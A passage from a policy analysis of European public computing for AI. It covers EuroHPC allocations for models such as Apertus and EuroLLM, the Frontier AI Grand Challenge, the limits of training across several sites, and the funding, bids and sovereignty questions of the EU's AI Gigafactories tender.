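| Apertus 70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | Alps | About 6 million | 6.7 × 10^24 |

The compute figure for Apertus comes from its team, and the others are calculated with the formula. The Prelude estimate assumes 40% utilisation of Leonardo's A100s.

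The formula gives 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP for Apertus, within 7% of the reported figure. The GPU hours imply a utilisation of about 31%, so a planner who assumed 40% would have asked for too little time.

On older chips the difference is much larger. At JUPITER's assumed speed, TildeOpen would have taken 250,000 GPU hours, but on LUMI it took six times as many. In *EngGPT2* (2026), about 250,000 hours on A100s, the type of GPU in Leonardo, yielded 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP, which is less than the first table assumes for 50,000 hours. A startup that wins a Fast Lane award on Leonardo should therefore expect a much smaller model than the 7-billion-parameter example.

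The four models trained on EuroHPC machines each used between 3 × 10^23 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about a thousandth of 5 × 10^26. The whole of JUPITER could complete any of these runs in less than a day. Apertus used over ten times as much compute as any of them and was still below the AI Act's threshold.

### How much of a machine one team gets

Tilde used 768 of LUMI's nearly 12,000 GPUs, and OpenEuroLLM used 1,024 of Leonardo's nearly 14,000. Both had about 7% of the machine.

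The 15% ceiling on industrial use makes it hard for a company to get much more. On JUPITER, the ceiling is equivalent to 3,600 chips. If one company received the entire quota for a year, it would have about 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP, less than a tenth of 5 × 10^26, and none of the quota would be left for other companies.

A team can do better when the host centre supports it. Apertus was trained on up to 4,096 of the 10,752 GH200s in Alps, according to *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026). To meet release deadlines, the centre's engineers temporarily moved servers to the project from other parts of the machine. Preparing the training text still put so much load on the shared storage system that other users temporarily had less access to it. Training speed also varied from run to run, so the engineers had to move the data to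 faster storage to steady it.

Developers also need computing time beyond the final training run. They first try out designs and data mixtures on smaller models, and many of these experiments fail. The *Apertus 1.5* (2026) project, which extended the Swiss models, logged about 2 million GPU hours in its main training runs but received 9 million in total. The rest had to cover experiments, testing, later training stages and idle time.

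OpenEuroLLM's awards show the same pattern. The consortium received 1.5 million GPU hours on LUMI in May 2025 for experiments (OpenEuroLLM, 2025). That month, it and the EuroLLM team also won 3 million hours on Leonardo solely to generate synthetic training text, according to Unbabel's *EuroLLM and OpenEuroLLM Secure Supercomputing Power to Build a Multilingual Synthetic AI Dataset for Europe* (2025). In December 2025, OpenEuroLLM became the first AI project with strategic access to several EuroHPC machines at once, receiving over 10 million GPU hours across LUMI, Leonardo, JUPITER and MareNostrum 5. AI Sweden, one of its partners, says the project will need more. Prelude's training run probably used less than a tenth of these awards combined. The project also lists a 32-billion-parameter run among its training stages.

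Frontier developers also need large amounts of computing power for reinforcement learning and for inference for paying customers. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and learns from scores on its attempts, so the developer must repeatedly run the model as well as train it. A company with its own cluster can move chips between these jobs from week to week, but a EuroHPC award for a single project does not allow this.

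### The Frontier AI Grand Challenge

The EU's most direct response to this problem is to give one team a much larger award. It tried a smaller version in 2024, when four startups shared 8 million GPU hours on LUMI and Leonardo. In February 2026 the Commission launched the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, which offered a single winner up to 2.5% of overall EuroHPC computing capacity for a year (EuroHPC JU, 2026). Entrants had to propose a model with capacity equivalent to at least 400 billion parameters.

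EUROPA, a consortium led by Domyn, won the Frontier AI Grand Challenge (European Commission, *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner of the Frontier AI Grand Challenge*, 2026). Its partners include two institutes of Germany's Fraunhofer research organisation. EUROPA plans an open-source model of about 500 billion parameters for 2027, according to 葉. The model must cover all 24 official EU languages. Domyn (2026) calls the award one of the EU's largest ever allocations of AI computing.

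EuroHPC did not state the award in GPU hours, but its January 2026 hardware count allows an estimate. Its systems in operation or about to enter service had 57,428 GPUs. A 2.5% share is about 1,440 GPUs, or 12.6 million GPU hours over a year. If every GPU were like JUPITER's, that would supply 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. If "EuroHPC capacity" means only EuroHPC's own share of the machines, the figure is about half that.

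The award supplies enough compute for a model of the planned size if the model is a mixture of experts, which the competition encouraged. Training EUROPA with 50 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP and leave some of the awarded hours for experiments. A model that used all 500 billion parameters for every token would need ten times as much compute, which is more than the award can supply.

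So the consortium can probably build what it promised, but the result may not be a frontier model. The Commission says that EUROPA will perform at the forefront of global AI, but the competition set its requirement by parameter count, which is a poor guide to how much computing goes into training. The whole award provides at most a twenty-eighth of 5 × 10^26 FLOP. To match the leading developers with that much computing, EUROPA would need far better methods than theirs.

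### Training across several sites

Another reply is to link the machines. In EuroMesh, a software model with a short report, pooling Europe's public computers comes out ahead of waiting years for gigawatt data centres to get grid power (smashini, 2026, *Can Europe train a frontier AI model on the compute it owns?*). *Federated Coordination for European AI Infrastructure*, a proposal on a Commission forum, likewise suggests that Europe's advantage may lie in coordinating its scattered machines rather than copying the largest American developers.

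Limited bandwidth makes it difficult to train one model across several sites. In ordinary training, the chips divide a batch of text between them, calculate corrections to the model's parameters, and combine those corrections before starting the next batch. Within one supercomputer, a very fast network carries the corrections between chips, but between sites they must travel over outside lines.

When training a model that uses all of its 500 billion parameters for every token, a site like JUPITER could process a batch of 8.4 million tokens in under three seconds at 40% utilisation. OpenEuroLLM used that batch size for Prelude. The corrections, at two bytes per parameter, come to a terabyte. According to Coles and colleagues, the outside connection of the Swiss centre that runs Alps carries 400 gigabits per second. Sending a terabyte over such a line takes 20 seconds, so the chips would be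 idle most of the time. They would be idle for an even larger share of the time with a mixture-of-experts model of the same size, because it needs less calculation per token but has just as many parameters to synchronise.

Sites can avoid most of this traffic if each trains its own copy of the model and they merge the copies only occasionally. If they merged every 500 batches, the 20-second transfer would happen about once every 22 minutes. However, the copies diverge between merges, and a slow site may contribute corrections to an outdated version of the model. EuroHPC JU has awarded 800,000 node hours on LUMI for a trial of this approach with a 32-billion-parameter model, starting in November 2025. The plan includes giving less weight to late contributions and filtering out faulty ones.

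Even perfect links between the machines would not close the gap, because JUPITER accounts for most of the capacity. Ciccone (2025), in *BOOM*, lists the chips in JUPITER, LUMI, Leonardo and MareNostrum 5. Given the speed of each chip type, the four together are only about 1.6 times as fast as JUPITER alone. If all four stopped their scientific work and data transfer between them caused no slowdown, a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would still take about 390 days. Pooling makes more sense for a project of Apertus's size, which may be more than any one host wants to accommodate.

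### The case for smaller and specialised models

Bas and Acelas instead concluded from the shortage that EuroHPC should leave frontier models to others and serve users who cannot otherwise get computing time, with projects in areas such as health care, cybersecurity and climate adaptation. They also proposed giving computing time to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises general-purpose models, so that it could evaluate frontier systems, which takes far less computing than training them.

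The European language models give this view some support. In human evaluations, TildeOpen made up to 90% fewer errors per 100 words than Google's Gemma 2 in lower-resource languages, although Tilde trained it on just 2 trillion tokens. On one standard translation test, limited to official EU languages, EuroLLM-22B scored 83.9, compared with 84.0 for Google's Gemma 3 27B, the best open model in the comparison.

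The European models are weaker in general ability. On MMLU-Pro, a difficult exam across many subjects, EuroLLM-22B scored 50.8% and Apertus 70B 41.9%, while Qwen 3 32B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 74.1%. None of these is a frontier model, so the gap between the European models and the best commercial systems is even larger. A European hospital or bank that needs strong reasoning would do better to fine-tune Qwen than EuroLLM, and an AI Factory can help it do so.

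That is a sensible use of a few thousand GPU hours, but it leaves European firms dependent on models that others have trained. The EU's AI Gigafactories programme, with up to 100,000 chips per site, is meant to address this. At JUPITER's speed per chip, a developer with sole use of a 100,000-chip site could complete the 5 × 10^26 run in about 145 days.

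## The AI Gigafactories, 2025 to 2026

In February 2025, von der Leyen announced InvestAI, a plan to raise €200 billion for AI in Europe, with €20 billion reserved for AI Gigafactories. The Commission envisaged up to five Gigafactories, each with about 100,000 advanced chips, roughly four times as many as JUPITER. It had proposed the AI Factories just over a year earlier, and none of them had opened yet.

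By June 2025, companies and consortia had submitted 76 expressions of interest. Von der Leyen called the response "overwhelming" in a September speech quoted in Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026). But the expressions of interest did not commit anyone to spending money, and the rules for the actual competition did not yet exist.

### Eighteen months from announcement to tender

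EuroHPC had no legal power to support AI Gigafactories until Regulation 2026/150 took effect on 20 January 2026, as EuroHPC JU (2026) announced that day. The regulation allowed the EU and participating states to contribute directly to a Gigafactory, but they chose to buy computing time instead.

The European Commission planned to open the competition in the first quarter of 2026, according to its *EuroHPC Regulation amended to strengthen Europe’s AI and quantum capabilities*. News reports in the spring described a shrinking number of bidders. EuroHPC opened the competition on 30 July.

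National funding was one difficulty. In March, the European AI Forum, a federation of AI associations that represents more than 3,000 companies, warned EuroHPC in *Ensuring European Sovereignty in the AI Gigafactory Selection Process* (2026) that many states had already adopted their 2026 budgets. It added that some governments wanted to use the EU's pandemic recovery fund, but had to sign contracts for that money by June and spend it by August. The tender opened after the June deadline.

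Eighteen member states have signed the agreement to buy computing time jointly, according to CDE Almería's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe’s computing capacity*, a repost of the Commission's launch text. The AI Factory hosts that have not signed are Austria, Bulgaria, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Romania and Slovenia. Croatia has signed, though it has neither an AI Factory nor an Antenna.

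### Two lots and two phases

The plan now allows up to seven sites instead of five, and they can start much smaller. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) divide the sites into two lots, and each site is to grow in two phases.

| Per site | Lot 1 (medium) | Lot 2 (large) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of sites | Up to 4 | Up to 3 |
| Minimum chips, phase 1 | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum chips, phase 2 | 75,000 | 100,000 |
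| Power capacity, phase 2 | 120 MW | 150 MW |
| EU money, phase 1 | Up to €100 million | Up to €200 million |
| EU money, phase 2 | Up to €400 million more | Up to €800 million more |

Press accounts sometimes confuse these figures. *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (McNeil, 2026) applies a minimum of 100,000 chips to all seven sites, but that minimum applies only to the three large ones, and only after they expand. EuroHPC puts JUPITER at around 24,000 chips by the same measure, so a medium-sized Gigafactory could open at about JUPITER's size.

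The minimums are also measured in "H100 equivalents" rather than physical chips. The H100 is an NVIDIA chip from 2022 that is about as fast as the GH200s in JUPITER. Each newer chip gets an index score based on its memory bandwidth and its speed at several levels of numerical precision. The formula gives NVIDIA's B200 chip a score of about 3.3, based on the company's published figures, so a bidder could meet the 100,000 minimum with roughly 30,000 B200s.

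Almost 30% of the B200's score comes from 4-bit arithmetic, which the H100 does not support and which developers use mostly for inference. In 16-bit training, a B200 is only about 2.3 times as fast as an H100. At 40% utilisation, 30,000 B200s would take about seven months to complete a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, while 100,000 of the chips used in JUPITER would take less than five months. Bidders may install more than the minimum, and larger sites score better in the evaluation, but the EU's payment caps stay the same.

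### How the money works

EuroHPC estimates that each Gigafactory will cost at least €4–5 billion. Private investors are supposed to carry most of that, in these steps:

1. A consortium of companies and investors, possibly with public partners, raises the money and builds the site. It also pays for the land, the buildings, the electricity and the staff.
2. On behalf of the EU and the states involved, EuroHPC signs a framework contract with the consortium, along with a first order for computing time.
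3. The consortium has up to 18 months to get its phase 1 chips running. The public buyers pay nothing until the site has passed a technical audit.
4. The EU and the states then pay for their computing time in instalments over five years. The EU pays no more than 17% of the cost of the computing infrastructure or the cap for that lot, whichever is lower, and the states at least match it.
5. If the next EU budget provides the money, EuroHPC places further orders, and the consortium has up to 12 months to expand to full size.

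The "computing infrastructure" covers chips, servers, storage, networks, racks, cooling equipment and software, but not the building. Suppose that a consortium spends €4 billion on it, split between the phases in proportion to each phase's minimum number of chips, and that the states match the EU's payments exactly.

| | Lot 1 (medium) | Lot 2 (large) |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 investment | €1,333 million | €1,600 million |
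| 17% of that | €227 million | €272 million |
| EU pays | €100 million (cap) | €200 million (cap) |
| Phase 2 investment | €2,667 million | €2,400 million |
| 17% of that | €453 million | €408 million |
| EU pays | €400 million (cap) | €408 million (17% limit) |
| EU total | €500 million | €608 million |
| EU and states together | €1,000 million | €1,216 million |
| Share of the €4 billion | 25% | 30% |

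The cap binds in both phases for the medium site. For the large site it binds only in phase 1, because 17% of phase 2's cost would exceed €800 million only if that phase cost more than €4.7 billion. The specifications could also mean that the 17% applies to the whole project in each phase. In that case, the large site could get up to €680 million from the EU, and the medium site's figures would not change.

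Only the phase 1 money is committed. The EU is providing €1 billion across seven sites, and the member states at least as much. The other €4 billion of EU money depends on the 2028–2034 budget, which the member states and the European Parliament have yet to agree. The widely reported €10 billion in public funding includes EU and member-state contributions for both phases. Stan (2026) correctly noted in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* that only about €1 billion had been committed. In the example, an investor deciding today can count on public orders worth 5% of the hardware cost at the medium site and 10% at the large one.

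### Buying time instead of owning machines

EuroHPC owns the AI Factory machines and shares their computing hours with the host countries. At a Gigafactory, EuroHPC and the states are only customers, and the consortium can sell the rest of its capacity at market prices.

The public share of computing time will probably be small at first. At a large site, the EU and the states would together pay €80 million a year in phase 1. At an assumed price of €2.50 per H100-equivalent hour, that would buy 32 million hours, or about 9% of what 40,000 chips can supply in a year. The share could be higher because EuroHPC expects a volume discount, or lower because it is buying more than computing time.

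In the first orders for the large sites, 60% of the time is for managed computing with developer tools and 40% is for ready-made AI services, such as models that are already running. For the medium sites, the split is 50/50. This arrangement partly provides the cloud-style service that critics found missing from EuroHPC's supercomputers, and it may be more useful to small firms and public offices than raw GPU hours.

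It is less helpful to a team that wants to train a frontier model on public computing time. EuroHPC can ask for one large, undivided block of chips for such a job, but the operator only has to make its best efforts to provide it. A developer that needs most of a site for several months would have to become a paying customer.

CEPS found that most AI Factories are in places where electricity is expensive. The purchase model corrects this weakness. A Gigafactory's operator pays its own electricity bill and competes partly on the price it offers public users, so it has good reason to build where power is cheap.

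### The bids so far

EuroHPC originally set a single deadline of 12 November 2026. In October it moved the date to 3 December because no offers had come in, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). The lack of offers does not necessarily mean a lack of interest, since a tender can run to 300 pages and few bidders would file one three weeks early.

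In a second postponement on 5 November, EuroHPC moved the deadline for medium sites to 4 February 2027 to give all member states time to finish their budget procedures and commit money, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). Anyone who had already filed a tender for either lot had to resubmit it. The deadline for large sites stayed at 3 December, and two days after it passed there was still no public count of the bids.

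Several groups had announced plans beforehand:

- **Spain.** The partners are the state technology investor SETT, Telefónica, the construction group ACS, the bank Santander, the software company Multiverse Computing and the Catalan government. In September the bid was far behind schedule, according to Economía Digital's *La candidatura española para la gigafactoría europea de IA* (2026). The sale of more than 13 hectares of land at Móra la Nova, in southern Catalonia, won approval only in mid-November. Segre's *Aprovada la venda del sòl per a la gigafactoria d’IA* (2026) gives 3 December as the deadline, which implies a bid for a large site.
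- **Portugal.** A bid led by the state development bank would build at Sines, a deep-water port with undersea cables. Portugal is offering up to €200 million for computing time, according to The Portugal Brief's *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid* (2026). That is the sum a large site needs from its states in phase 1.
- **Nordic and Baltic countries.** Nokia, Telia, Skeleton and the cloud companies Nscale and Verda announced a joint bid on 16 November. Stan (2026), in *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*, lists sites in Oulu in Finland, Iru in Estonia and Valmiera in Latvia, with a Swedish one still to be chosen.

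Under the tender, at least one site in a cross-border project must reach 75,000 H100 equivalents on its own, so the Nordic-Baltic group cannot simply divide its chips evenly among four countries. If only one site reaches that threshold, the EU divides its money among the sites in proportion to their chips.

A government's pledge is tied to a site on its own territory. According to EuroHPC JU's *FAQs AI Gigafactories*, the pledge lapses if EuroHPC selects no site there, though the government can still support a site elsewhere. Good bids that are not selected may go on a reserve list.

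At the launch, EuroHPC expected to choose the winners in early 2027 and the sites to be operating within 18 months, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). That still looks possible for the large sites, but evaluation of the medium ones cannot start before February, so their awards are likely to come later. A consortium that signs in mid-2027 and uses all 18 months would open its site at the end of 2028, nearly four years after the InvestAI announcement, and expand it to full size after that. EuroHPC has little room for further delay because the phase 1 money comes from an EU budget that ends in December 2027.

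### Who will use all this computing?

Interface and the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, have published scenarios of demand for the Gigafactories, and the European Parliament's research service has also questioned whether demand will be sufficient. Interface had already expected businesses to make limited use of the AI Factories, which are free for small firms, while the Gigafactories have to find paying customers.

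At the large site in the example, €4 billion of hardware spread over five years costs €800 million a year. Running 150 megawatts around the clock at €100 per megawatt-hour adds about €130 million a year. If the EU and the states spread their full €1.2 billion over the same five years, they would cover about €240 million a year. Other customers would have to pay nearly €700 million a year to cover the rest, not counting staff, buildings or interest.

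Europe's best-known AI developers are not obvious customers for the gigafactories, because a company with its own machines has less reason to rent someone else's. Mistral now runs one of the EU's largest AI data centres, as McNeil notes, and Domyn is expanding its own supercomputer. Their investments do suggest that there is real demand for computing in Europe and that lenders will finance the capacity to meet it.

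The Commission's answer is that a guaranteed public customer should reassure the investors who put up the rest of the money. Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen calls access to computing on this scale "a strategic necessity". The contracts also protect taxpayers fairly well. Public payments start only when a working site has passed its audit, financial experts examine every business plan, and the larger orders come later. If customers fail to appear, the investors lose money first, which may explain why some of the early enthusiasm faded once the terms became clear.

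EuroHPC also wanted to limit the competition to experienced operators. The preliminary terms in EuroHPC JU's *Info session AI Gigafactories* (2026) required bidders to have an average annual turnover above €200 million and to have built and run an AI site of at least 5 megawatts. This is a sensible filter, though a large Gigafactory must eventually supply 30 times that much power.

### American cloud companies as customers

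The quickest way to fill a Gigafactory would be to rent a large part of it to an American cloud company. The European AI Forum supports the programme but fears that Europe could spend billions reinforcing its dependence on such companies. In its March letter, the Forum asked EuroHPC to bar consortia in which large non-European cloud companies hold a dominant position, and to reserve computing capacity for European users, with rare exceptions.

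EuroHPC met the first request in part. Each project's coordinator must be established in the EU, controlled by Europeans and actually in charge of the work. The site must be in an EU country, and qualified staff of the coordinator or the host must run its critical systems from within the EU. American companies may still join a consortium because the United States is on the list of eligible countries.

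The second request largely failed. The EuroHPC JU specifications allow global cloud companies to be anchor customers, meaning large buyers that commit early. These customers keep control of the capacity they rent and the services they sell using it, and those services are exempt from the tender's rules on sovereignty and keeping data in the EU. Open Future, a think tank that works on digital public goods, considers this a risky bet.

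The exemption matters because American courts can order a US company to hand over data it controls, even if the data is stored abroad. A European hospital that bought an AI service from such a company would have the same legal exposure whether the service ran in a Gigafactory or in the company's own data centre. The Gigafactory and its operator would be European, but the hospital's contract would be with the US company.

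EuroHPC responds that big cloud companies can help a site open on time and cover its costs, particularly in phase 1. Bidders must also present a timetable for widening their customer base. End users must be screened across the whole site, including the part that an anchor customer rents, and a body of public representatives must approve any access deal with a foreign entity that raises security concerns. The screening and approval rules protect against hostile users but do little about commercial dependence, which was the Forum's main complaint.

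The demand and sovereignty objections are hard to satisfy together. A strict ban on foreign cloud companies would exclude some of the few customers able to rent tens of thousands of chips, but a site that depends on those companies may add little to Europe's independence. A reasonable compromise would have been to cap the share that any one foreign company could rent and lower the cap as European customers arrived.

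### American chips

Each site will also need tens of thousands of advanced chips, and the realistic suppliers are American. The AI Factories, including LUMI-AI, also depend on American suppliers. An American export restriction could stop a Gigafactory from expanding, regardless of who owns the site.

The Commission has responded by signing letters of intent with AMD, NVIDIA and Qualcomm, as a follow-up to the EU-US trade deal, so that consortia can get the hardware they need, according to CDE Almería. These letters are weak protection against a government that changes its export policy, so bidders must also show how they would handle export controls, price rises and dependence on a single supplier.

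The tender is stricter about European software than European hardware. Bidders must plan to have a European-controlled set of cloud and AI software running within four years of opening. It only encourages them to use European chips, by phase 2 and where the chips are competitive. The scoring also rewards scale, low prices and the latest processors, which all favour established American designs. A consortium that gave a fifth of its site to a new European chip would take a commercial risk and might lose points.

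EuroHPC could have reserved part of the computing time it buys for European chips, which would have given the chipmakers a first large customer without making a whole site depend on their hardware. The Commission says only that consortia may set aside part of their hardware purchases for European startups. A programme that needs to open by about 2028 probably has to buy American chips, but five years of guaranteed public orders would have been a good opportunity to start changing that.
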